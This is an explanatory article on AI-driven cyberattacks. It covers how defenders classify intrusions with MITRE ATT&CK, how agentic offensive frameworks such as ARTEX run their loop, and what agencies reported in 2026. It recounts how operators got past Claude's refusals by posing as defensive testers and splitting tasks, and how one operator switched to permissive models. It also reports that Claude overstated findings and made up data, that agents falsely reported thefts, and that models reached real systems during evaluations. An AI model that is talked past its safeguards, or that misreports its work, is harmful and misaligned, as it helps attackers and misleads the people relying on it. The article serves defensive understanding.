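# AI-driven cyberattacks: how defenders judge what is new and test against it

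## How intrusions are described and what would make one new

An AI-driven cyberattack is a break-in to a computer network in which a language model does some of the work that used to need a human hacker. Some attackers only ask a chatbot to draft a phishing email or explain a published software flaw. Others give a model a target and a set of hacking tools. The model then chooses a step, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one, sometimes with a person approving the important steps. Software that lets a model work this way is called an agentic offensive framework.

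Much of network defence is based on past attacks. Defenders study how intruders behaved, write rules to detect that behaviour, and test the rules by imitating it. Much of this work loses its value if AI tools find ways in that nobody has used before. It stays useful if the tools repeat known methods faster and against more victims, but defenders then have to keep up. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI mostly cuts the operator time an attack needs, a change "in timelines, not in type". Whether that is right depends on what counts as a type, which defenders mostly decide by using one catalogue.

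MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE keeps. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a series of exercises on a live part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. Both teams needed the same words for the same behaviour, so MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company and cloud networks in the October 2026 release, which has separate sets for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

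MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses password theft to explain the levels. The tactic is the attacker's reason for a step, here to get hold of credentials. The technique is the general method, in this case dumping credentials, which means copying them out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific method, for instance copying them from a particular store. The procedure is what one attacker did, such as using PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to inject code into lsass.exe, the process that handles Windows logons, and read passwords from its memory. People in the field shorten tactics, techniques and procedures to TTPs.

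### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a company runs a web shop on a Windows server and keeps its customer records on a file server on the same network. An attacker wants the records.

The shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The attacker types a fragment of database code instead of a product name, a technique called SQL injection, and gets the server to run commands. The first command prints the server's network settings. The shop's software runs with administrator rights, and an administrator logged on that morning, so the attacker can read the administrator's password out of memory. The attacker uses it to log on to the file server, packs the customer records into an archive and uploads the archive to a cloud storage account. The table below describes the same events in ATT&CK's terms, and its last column gives some of the records that each step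 may leave behind.

| Tactic | Technique | Procedure | Possible records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | One string of database code sent to this search box | Odd web request, server errors, a server process starting a command shell |
| Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery | `ipconfig` run in that shell | Process creation |
| Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping, sub-technique LSASS Memory | PowerShell script that injects code into lsass.exe | Script execution, one process accessing another |
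| Lateral Movement | Remote Services | Remote Desktop logon with the administrator's password | Logon session, network connection |
| Collection | Data Staged, sub-technique Local Data Staging (T1074.001) | Password-protected archive in the folder `C:\Windows\Temp` | File creation |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Upload to a newly opened storage account | Outgoing connection, volume of traffic |

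The shop is invented, but the steps are ordinary. The handling of the archive, for example, is modelled on the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon. According to MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* page, the group has saved stolen files in the same Windows folder and packed collected data into password-protected archives. Governments also publish their findings in this form. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued a joint advisory on the group, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, with an appendix that lists the group's activity by tactic and technique.

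The table's rows follow the order of this intrusion, but ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all. The attacker might well return to Discovery after reaching the file server. A single procedure can also involve several techniques. For example, the PowerShell script in the Credential Access row involves PowerShell, process injection and the reading of logon memory, each of which has its own ATT&CK entry.

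The table leaves out the attacker's route, which ran from the web server to the file server by way of one administrator's password. That sequence of steps through a particular network is the attack path. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) point out in *Attack Flow* that a list of techniques does not show what enabled the next step or where a defender could have broken the sequence. Their tool, from a research centre at MITRE, is designed to show how the steps connect.

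### What defenders see

During an intrusion, defenders see alerts, logs, case notes and endpoint evidence, as Cunningham and Robbins put it, rather than that table. Someone has to work out afterwards which of these belong together. The raw material is telemetry, the records that machines and network equipment keep of their own activity. The current ATT&CK release sorts these records for company and cloud networks into 106 types, such as process creation, logon session start, file creation and network connection creation. Each record has fields, which for a process might include the program's name, the command typed, the user, the time and the parent process (the program that started it).

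A detection rule is a condition on such fields. For example, a rule might raise an alert if a command shell starts and its parent is w3wp.exe, the process that runs websites on Microsoft's web server. Websites seldom need to open command shells, so this alert deserves attention. For the shop's first step, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) page recommends linking several records into a chain: an unusual request, then a burst of errors or odd paths, then a server process that starts a shell or loads a strange module, then possibly an outgoing connection. Such structured advice is fairly recent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October 2025 describe how "detection strategies", with analytics under them, replaced the older detection notes.

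A rule can only use fields that exist in the data it searches. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). The logs were arriving and the search tool worked, but the search could never have found anything because proxy logs contain no file hashes.

Not every technique in the catalogue deserves an alert. Strom and colleagues give the example of `ipconfig`, which belongs in the catalogue because intruders run it. Technicians also run it all day, and an alert each time would overwhelm the analysts, so keeping a record that someone can consult later may be enough coverage. They also advise collecting data on logons with valid accounts, but seldom raising an alert on a logon without further context. On that advice, the shop's defenders would probably get an alert for the command shell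 and perhaps one for the tampering with lsass.exe. The `ipconfig` command and the Remote Desktop logon would be logged without an alert, because they look like an administrator's ordinary work.

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, names two qualities of a signal that trade off against each other. Precision is how well the signal separates malicious activity from normal activity, and robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid producing it. A rule that matches the hash of a known malicious file is very precise, because no harmless file has that hash, but it has almost no robustness, because changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Feffer's employer, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ranks signals on five levels in its scoring scheme, *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0*. The lowest level is "ephemeral values". Above it, in ascending order, are signals tied to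 a tool the attacker brought, signals tied to tools already on the machine, signals common to some ways of performing a technique, and signals inherent to the technique itself, which an attacker can avoid only by giving up the technique.

### Why "is it new?" has no single answer

An attack may be new even if every step has an entry in ATT&CK, because MITRE decides what gets an entry with defenders' convenience in mind. According to Strom and colleagues, when someone reports an unfamiliar behaviour, MITRE's curators ask whether it serves a different aim, whether attackers perform it differently, and whether it calls for different detection or mitigation. If the behaviour is not conceptually different in how attackers carry it out or how defenders counter it, it probably goes into an existing entry.

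MITRE gave process injection, which hides malicious code inside a harmless running program, its own entry in the catalogue because its core behaviour differs from related methods and detecting it takes live data about what processes do to each other. SQL injection is very common and has its own literature and software tools, but MITRE added it as a detail under the entry for exploiting flaws in internet-facing programs because it is one way of doing that.

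This makes some headings very broad. MITRE created the page for Exploit Public-Facing Application in April 2018. Its examples now include flaws in mail servers, firewalls, routers, VPN gateways and accounting systems, and the flaws' identifiers in the public register of vulnerabilities run from 2010 to 2026. If someone discovered a flaw tomorrow in a product nobody has attacked before, it would almost certainly be added to these examples, and the attack that used it would not count as a new technique.

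The headings also change without any change in what attackers do. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April report that the tactic Defense Evasion has been split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The catalogue has grown since 2015 partly through new kinds of behaviour and partly through its extension from Windows to Linux, macOS and cloud services, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how inventive attackers have become.

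The record behind the entries is also incomplete, because the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, according to Strom and colleagues. MITRE takes some account of unpublished cases, but a technique missing from ATT&CK is still better described as not well reported than as never used.

### Five things that can be new

An intrusion can be new in any of five respects: the vulnerability, the technique, the attack path, the procedure, and the way the attacker runs the operation. It can be new in one and familiar in the other four. This division is an aid to analysis and is not part of any official standard.

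**The vulnerability.** In 2024 attackers broke into servers running Versa Director, a network management product, through a flaw that only later received its identifier, CVE-2024-39717. MITRE lists this zero-day under the same technique as old SQL injection attacks. AI models can find such flaws. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Rules that recognise the exploit for one particular flaw will miss an exploit for a new one. Rules that look for what the attacker does next have a fair chance of catching the intrusion. If the attacker uses the new flaw to open a command shell from a web server process, the w3wp.exe rule still works.

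New techniques in ATT&CK's sense are rarer, and the examples are more arguable. One candidate is LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian group APT28 deployed. According to CSIS, it carried prepared prompts for a language model and used the model for reconnaissance and intelligence collection, possibly to avoid detection. Getting some instructions from a model during an intrusion does seem a different way of doing things, and the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added several AI-related techniques. However, the security firm CrowdStrike judged that LAMEHUG brought no meaningful gain in effectiveness. A new technique exposes a gap in existing rules because nobody has described the behaviour to be detected, and it may leave its traces in records that the defender does not collect. The gap is seldom total, though, because the malware still has to run the commands it gets from the model, and those can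 set off old rules.

Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* illustrates attack paths with a shared server that hundreds of people log on to. An attacker who controls the server can steal the credentials of two of them, User46 and User128. User46 is an administrator on one workstation, where the attacker can steal User1's credentials. User128 is an administrator on a different workstation, where the attacker can steal User34's credentials. User1 and User34 are both administrators on the target machine. The attacker therefore has two paths to the target, and the techniques are the same on both. The attacker steals credentials and logs on with them, then does both again.

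Suppose defenders have dealt with an intrusion through the workstation User46 and now face one through User128. A good rule against credential dumping catches both if it runs on every machine. The second intrusion gets through if User128 has no sensor, or if the alert depends on a sequence of steps that the defenders learned from the first. A new path therefore mostly defeats rules that depend on where the attacker acts or in what order.

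Windows lets users schedule a program to run later, and intruders use this to keep their access after a restart. Feffer lists several ways to create such a task: through PowerShell, by editing the Registry (the database of Windows settings) directly, with the command-line tool schtasks.exe, or from a task definition in an XML file. ATT&CK groups all of these procedures under one sub-technique. A rule that looks for schtasks.exe will miss an attacker who edits the Registry, even though the defender's chart shows the sub-technique as covered.

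Feffer calls these distinct routes "implementations", a level between the technique and an individual attacker's commands, and proposes counting them. If a technique has eight known implementations and a defender's rules detect two, coverage is 2/8. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarise a case study of Volt Typhoon's behaviour in which high coverage of techniques hid gaps at the implementation level.

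An attacker can also make changes below the level of the implementation, such as renaming a file, reordering arguments or writing a new script that does the same job. These changes defeat every rule on the bottom level of the pyramid. Of the five kinds of novelty, this is the easiest for an attacker to produce and probably the one that existing rules miss most often. A language model that writes new scripts for each victim produces it automatically.

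**The way the attacker runs the operation** includes who makes the decisions, how fast the steps follow one another, and how many targets the attacker handles at once. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably Chinese and state-sponsored, in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks from reconnaissance to the removal of data. MITRE's page on exploiting public-facing applications lists the campaign alongside groups that did it by hand. A table of techniques has no row for the agent's role, which is what made the campaign remarkable. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic map real AI-enabled attacks onto ATT&CK and similarly question the assumption that the breadth of an attacker's techniques shows how much risk the attacker poses.

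An attack's scale and who makes its decisions can change separately. CSIS compares the espionage campaign with the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance across hundreds of servers. That reach was new for a lone operator, but the person still directed every stage.

This kind of novelty does not cause a rule that examines single events to miss anything. A rule that sends an alert when the command shell starts will do so whether a person or a model typed the command. The defence can still fail after the alert, if the attacker finishes before an analyst opens it or if forty alerts arrive together. Rules that count events per minute might even detect a fast attacker better than a slow one.

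### Counting paths

The difference between techniques and paths is easy to underrate, but simple arithmetic shows how large it can be.

Take an intrusion with six stages, like the one at the shop, and suppose that four techniques are available at each stage, all of them long known. The attacker's whole repertoire is 6 × 4 = 24 techniques. For the first stage there are 4 choices. Each of these can go with any of 4 choices at the second stage, which makes 16 combinations, then 64 after three stages, 256 after four, 1,024 after five, and

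$$4^6 = 4{,}096$$

complete paths. A defender who has studied a hundred different intrusions of this form has seen about 2.4% of the possibilities. The next attack is then quite likely to follow a path that nobody has recorded, without containing a single new technique. Adding one technique at one stage gives 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 paths, so one real invention brings 1,024 new paths with it. But the first 4,096 needed no invention at all.

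With the same figures, a defender can test all 24 techniques in four intrusions by using technique A at every stage of the first, technique B at every stage of the second, and so on. Every box on the chart is then ticked, but the defender has tried only 4 of the 4,096 paths, or about 0.1%.

If the defender had a rule for each of the 24 techniques that worked however and wherever the attacker performed it, the number of paths would not matter, because every path would set off six alerts. The number matters when detection depends on how steps combine, as it must for `ipconfig` and the Remote Desktop logon, which mean little on their own. Even then, rules that link two neighbouring stages need to cover only 80 pairs (5 × 16), not 4,096 paths, and sixteen well-chosen test runs can include every pair.

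It also bites when coverage is shallow. Give each technique eight implementations, and suppose that the defender's rules detect two of the eight, as in Feffer's illustration, for every one of the 24 techniques. The chart is green throughout. An attacker who picks implementations at random escapes notice at any one stage with probability 6/8, and at all six stages with probability

$$(6/8)^6 \approx 0.18$$

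so nearly one intrusion in five would pass from end to end without a single detection. The number of distinct attacks, counting implementations, is 32⁶, a little over a billion.

The large number of possible paths no longer protects the defender if the attacker learns from failure. Suppose the defence reliably blocks three of the four techniques at every stage, which is 75% coverage. Only one of the 4,096 paths remains open, and an attacker who commits to complete paths at random will hardly ever find it. But an attacker who tries the options at each stage and continues from the one that works needs at most 4 attempts per stage, or 24 in all. The failed attempts do make noise that an alert defender could use.

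The model is crude. Real choices are not independent, because some techniques work only on certain systems or only after the attacker has gained certain rights, which rules out many combinations. But real intrusions also skip stages, return to earlier ones and choose among many machines, which adds a great many more. The exact figure is therefore unimportant, but in real networks, as in the model, each stage multiplies the number of paths while only adding to the number of techniques.

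CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November based on incidents in American government bodies and critical infrastructure, depends on this difference. According to the alert, the frameworks change neither the TTPs that attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target, but greater speed and scale increase the number of organisations attacked and "the variety of attack paths pursued". Both claims can be true, because 24 techniques can be combined into 4,096 paths.

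In terms of the five kinds, CISA finds nothing new in the vulnerabilities or techniques, but it does find change in the paths and in how attackers run their operations. The P in TTPs stands for procedures, so read literally, CISA rules out any change there too. But MITRE defines a procedure as the specific implementation an attacker used, and it is hard to believe that tools built on models that write code as they go produce no new ones. CISA probably uses "TTPs" loosely, as most of the field does, to mean the general repertoire of known methods. Its statement is therefore weak evidence that rules matching particular file names and command lines will still work.

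The claim about variety is also harder to check than the claim about techniques. CISA gives no count of paths, before or after, and defenders cannot get one from the public catalogue. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (Ferraz and de Souza, 2025) found that the machine-readable version of ATT&CK does not encode the order of an attacker's steps, the conditions each step needs or the environment in which it took place. Only 35.6% of the techniques appear in any recorded campaign, and when the researchers searched the campaigns for recurring sequences, they found none that could be reused. A defender can check whether a technique is new by looking it up in the catalogue, but needs detailed accounts of individual intrusions to find out whether a path is new.

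## How AI intrusion tools work and why their attacks vary

The attack paths that CISA reports vary because of how these tools choose their next step. An ordinary vulnerability scanner runs checks that a programmer wrote in advance. An agentic offensive framework uses a language model to choose what to do after each result, so even the person who launches the attack doesn't know its whole route at the start.

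Many of these frameworks are penetration testing tools. In a penetration test, a system's owner lets someone break into it to learn its weaknesses, but the same software works just as well without permission.

### The loop

Suppose the attacker who wants the web shop's customer records hands the job to such a framework.

1. The operator enters the shop's address and the goal.
2. The framework sends the model this goal, a description of each available tool and instructions for requesting one. The model replies with a plan and a first request, to scan the shop's servers for services that are open to the internet.
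3. A model only produces text, so the framework carries out the request. It runs the scanner and collects the output.
4. The framework sends the output to the model, which picks out a web server, a login page and a search box.
5. The framework adds these to its record of the target, along with what it has tried so far.
6. The model chooses again from the fuller record. It might ask for a test of the search box and follow that up if the response contains a database error. If the response is unremarkable, it might turn to the login page.

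Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the model marks the goal as reached, the budget or the leads run out, or the operator stops it.

The tools in step 3 are mostly old. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an essay from a security consultancy, gives the usual order: find the organisation's servers, see which of them run websites, identify the services, check for known flaws and look for unlisted pages. Human testers follow the same steps with the same programs. The model adds follow-up on the results. For example, if a password turns up in an exposed file, a model can easily check whether it still works and what it opens.

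TrustedSec argues that this changes which systems are worth attacking. Attackers seldom spent days looking for a flaw in one company's own booking system, because it would work only against that company, whereas a flaw in a common product works against thousands of victims. Many organisations relied on this lack of attention without deciding to. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning about the best-known public framework, supports the argument. It lists supplier portals, employee applications and legacy services among the neglected systems that ARTEX is good at exploiting.

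### What the scaffolding adds

The scaffolding is everything around the model, including code, tools and memory. In TrustedSec's breakdown, the model supplies reasoning and proposed actions; the framework supplies tools, execution, stored state and permissions; and the particular deployment supplies the access. A change in any of these can change the outcome, so a framework's name is a poor guide to how capable a given run will be.

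Tools usually connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small server describes a tool to the model and accepts requests for it in a fixed format. Operators add another tool by adding another server. ARTEX, for instance, comes without software for controlling machines after a break-in, but operators can attach compatible tools through MCP, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco. Talos has seen ARTEX deployed alongside several control programs.

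A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works only from the text that the framework sends, and that text has a maximum length, which the scan results from a large network can easily exceed. Frameworks therefore store findings in files or a database and send the model a selection.

Splitting the work among several agents eases the same problem. An agent here is a model with its own instructions and tools, and several agents may share one model. A planner divides the goal into tasks and gives each to a worker. Each worker needs to see only the text for its own task. Workers can also attack different parts of a network, or different victims, at the same time.

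Some frameworks have agents check one another's results, but an agent that rereads another's notes may well accept the same mistake. Checking against an outside result, such as whether a stolen password works, is a much stronger test.

### A worked case: GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the design of the espionage campaign mentioned earlier. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The operation had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

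The operators built their framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One layer divided each attack into small technical tasks, passed them to Claude sub-agents, tracked progress and combined the results. MCP servers connected Claude to five kinds of tool: remote command execution on the operators' testing machines, a controllable browser, code analysis, software for checking vulnerabilities, and a callback service. The callback service waits for a signal from the target, which confirms that an exploit ran.

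The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source programs, and the operators put their own engineering into connecting them. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found standard tools in the agent-run campaigns they tracked for the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive testing and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

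| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Chose the targets and set up the false role |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped services and login systems, for several targets in parallel | Gave general direction |
| Exploitation | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and reported | Reviewed the report and approved the attack |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use and access to especially sensitive systems |
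| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Records | Kept structured notes on services, credentials and progress | Probably passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's two worked examples imply an even smaller human share of the hours. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the operator's time was short when Claude's was short and long when Claude's was long, the human share is about 3 to 5 percent.

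Neither figure measures who was in control. People chose the targets and decided whether to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what to take. Anthropic sees only what happened through Claude, so its estimate may leave out work the operators did elsewhere. But at its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which no team typing questions into a chatbot could manage. That pace is hard to explain unless the AI did much of the work itself.

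### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own framework. About ten months after Anthropic detected them, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published one called ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Cisco Talos, its planner agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks, its worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records assets, findings and progress in a graph that the agents share. GTG-1002's framework had a similar design but used notes instead of a graph.

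ARTEX differs in two ways. It has no model of its own and works with many outside ones, so an operator can replace a model that refuses. It also seems to run with less supervision. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), which draws on the same research, describes a campaign in which agents exchanged 400,791 messages on 292 objectives without a further prompt from the operator. The researchers saw this because ten ARTEX installations had databases open to the internet, and operators that careless may supervise their agents less than others do.

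The developer withdrew the original code in October 2026, but copies and modified versions survived. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control panels, counted by internet address. Most of them first appeared after the withdrawal. One operator can use several addresses, so there are probably fewer attackers than addresses.

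Other frameworks package the loop differently. PentAGI has a web page where the operator can design and watch the chain of attack steps. HexStrike AI connects to Claude Code or any other program that supports MCP, so it resembles the tool servers in GTG-1002's system more than the whole system. Hephaestus runs from a command line, and its operator can control it entirely through Telegram. Cisco Talos has seen it use outside services such as internet-wide scan databases and password crackers. Cairn and CyberStrikeAI are also public frameworks of this general kind. TrustedSec groups Cairn with ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike but cautions that their implementations differ, so the others may not contain a planner and graph like ARTEX's.

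An attacker may not need any of these. CyberInsider reports a case from Google's threat researchers in which a financially motivated attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared agent instructions to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours. Google's accounts suggest that attackers' use of AI changed quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mainly described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware writing in late 2025. By September 2026, according to the group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompting to agents.

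### Four reasons why two attacks differ

Two intrusions that use the same framework will rarely look alike, for four separate reasons, only one of which involves the defence.

Chance is the simplest. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random. Suppose that at each of six stages the model has three options and picks them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two runs make the same choice at one stage with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, and at all six with probability

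$$0.54^6 \approx 0.025$$

so two attacks on identical networks would follow the same path about one time in forty, even though the model has a strong favourite at every stage.

Models also write and rewrite code. Claude wrote exploits for the flaws it found in GTG-1002's targets, and TrustedSec describes agents that write small scripts as they go. Long before language models, malware authors automated ways to disguise a program by encrypting or reshuffling its code for each victim. A model can also change how the program performs the same task.

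The third reason attacks vary is that targets have different weaknesses. If one shop has a vulnerable search box and another has left a password in a public file, the same framework takes a different route into each, even if neither shop has any defences beyond its ordinary settings.

The fourth reason is that a step fails and the attacker does something else because of the failure. Only this is adaptation, since the other three can produce a great deal of variation without the attacker responding to anything the defender does.

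A thought experiment can separate adaptation from variation caused by chance, code or what the attacker finds. Suppose the same attack runs twice on exact copies of one network, with the same random draws, but security software blocks attacks only on the first copy. The two runs match until the first block because chance, code and findings are the same in both. If the attacker then chooses a different next step because of the block, it is adapting. An ordinary script that tries a second method whenever the first fails also adapts minimally, but only to failures its author foresaw. A model can read an unfamiliar error message and propose something nobody programmed, though it may misread the cause. For example, an unanswered request could mean a block, a crashed server or a mistyped address.

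Public evidence suggests, but does not prove, that ARTEX adapts. TrustedSec, drawing on Microsoft's reporting, writes that ARTEX can change its requests and its approach after a failure. The FBI lists four methods by which ARTEX tried to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage logons across a Windows network, and notes a block by endpoint protection. It also lists a search for Windows machines without CrowdStrike Falcon, a security product. This search is stronger evidence of adaptation than the four methods, because the attacker was gathering facts about the defence itself. A fixed list of attempts would have left the same four methods in the FBI's table. To distinguish adaptation from a fixed list, investigators need the order of the attempts and preferably the agent's own log.

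In the earlier six-stage model, an attacker who learned from failure soon found the one open path. This was mostly because the attacker could continue from the last successful stage, and less because they remembered what had failed. An attacker who keeps each foothold but forgets which techniques have failed needs 24 attempts on average, compared with 15 for one who remembers.

### Malware that asks a model for instructions

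The frameworks normally run on the attacker's side and call the model from there. In a different design, malware on the victim's machine queries a model for its next step. LAMEHUG, the APT28 malware with prepared prompts, works this way.

In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental script that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's source code so that security software would not recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's machine or network. If it had worked as intended, its code would have varied without adapting to defences, unless it also sent Gemini information about what the security software had caught.

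PROMPTSPY comes closer to a framework's loop. Google describes it as malware in which a model interprets the state of the infected system and generates commands to manipulate it, and sees it as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. The design allows adaptation, since the model could react to a failed command, but an ordinary program can also inspect a system and choose among prepared responses. To show that the model helped, someone would have to find cases that the prepared responses could not handle. CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG's model did not make it meaningfully more effective, which is a reason to doubt that PROMPTSPY's model does.

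This design also has weaknesses that the frameworks avoid. Malware that depends on an online model has to contact it from the victim's network, where defenders may notice the connection. Anyone who captures a copy of the malware can study its prompts, and the model's provider can cut off the account it uses. When the model runs on the attacker's side, only the resulting commands reach the victim's network.

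### Where the loop breaks

The most damaging failure is a false result that the framework treats as true. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings during the GTG-1002 operation and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check all its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

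The campaign with 292 objectives aimed to steal cryptocurrency, but nobody checked the agents' claims of success. Gibson reports 230 findings, some of them serious vulnerabilities, and earnings of $0. Some agents reported a theft because a web service had returned a success message, although no money had moved. Checking the attacker's wallet balance would have exposed the error, so using better evidence might have fixed the problem without a better model.

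False results also cause repetition. TrustedSec points out that repeated testing improves accuracy only if the model uses the responses to refine or reject its hypothesis. A model that has misclassified a page as vulnerable can keep probing it for hours, and each probe gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

Lost context has a similar effect. When the record grows too long to send, the framework has to shorten it and may drop a detail that looked minor. An agent may then retry a password that has already failed, or the framework may have to repeat a break-in because it lost the way back into a compromised machine. GTG-1002's notes let the operation resume after interruptions and let operators hand work to one another, but an agent that reads a false entry in such notes will build on it.

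Every turn of the loop also costs money, since providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Check Point's research, describes a campaign against ten services that sold certificates for signing iPhone apps. In two weeks the agents processed 36 billion tokens at a cost of roughly $700 to $1,500 and stole more than 300 certificates, three of which were usable. Each usable certificate therefore took 12 billion tokens but cost only about $230 to $500. At two to four cents per million tokens, an attacker can afford to waste a great many of them. Cost would matter more if the model were expensive or if defences forced the agents to make many more attempts.

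The loop can also stop if the model refuses, though perhaps not for long. In the installations Check Point examined, safeguards intervened only when the operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

The framework can also be a weak point, because it has to process whatever the target sends back. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how a system under attack could run code inside ARTEX's container, the isolated environment where the tool runs and keeps its credentials.

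## What investigators found in real intrusions

Reports of break-ins using the public frameworks began in the second half of 2026, soon after ARTEX appeared on GitHub. In a warning on 13 November, the FBI traced attacks using ARTEX back to at least August. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy among the sectors hit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

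By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It gives no count or starting date. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to CISA's alert and has issued its own advisory, whose title refers to increasing use of automated and AI-enabled tools.

### Old weaknesses, tried faster

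On 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes incidents it had seen. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), which relays that description, automated tools tried weaknesses in quick succession across an organisation's internet-facing services. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold from which an agent or a person continued the intrusion.

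Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency also says that the hacking tools the agents run give a typical attacker no new capability. It says the agent frameworks offer speed, exhaustive searching, instant learning from failure and low cost. In its example, an agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API (an interface through which programs exchange data) that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

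CISA similarly found that vulnerabilities and TTPs have not changed. Markovic also quotes Google's November report, which says "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as the examples.

However, "weakness" can mean either a specific hole or the kind of mistake behind it. Suppose an agent finds that a supplier portal, which one company wrote for itself, is open to SQL injection. The vulnerability is new in the strict sense that nobody knew about that hole, but the mistake behind it is decades old, and an agency could fairly call it familiar. TrustedSec and the FBI both expect the frameworks to do well against neglected systems like this, so the agencies' statements probably cover many holes that nobody had found before. The statements are better evidence that the kinds of mistake are old than that every hole was already on a public list.

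These incidents clearly show the last of the five kinds of novelty, a change in how attackers run the operation. CISA also reports variety in attack paths. New procedures are likely too, but neither agency reports on them.

Agreement among three governments is also weaker evidence than it seems. Canada contributed to the American alert, which refers readers to the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft, and many of these bodies share information about the same incidents. Accidents at the AI companies provide a more independent check. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. The companies were running the models, so nobody has to infer that AI was involved. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed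 credentials, which fits the agencies' account. But these cases can't show the most a model could do, because an agent that gets in easily has no need to try harder methods.

In the same article, from 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC dated the start of its "marked rise" to September. Both can be right if the rise had only just begun when Martin wrote. Part of the rise may also reflect better recognition, because defenders were learning during those weeks what an ARTEX intrusion looks like. By October they could identify some incidents that they would have classed as ordinary scanning in July.

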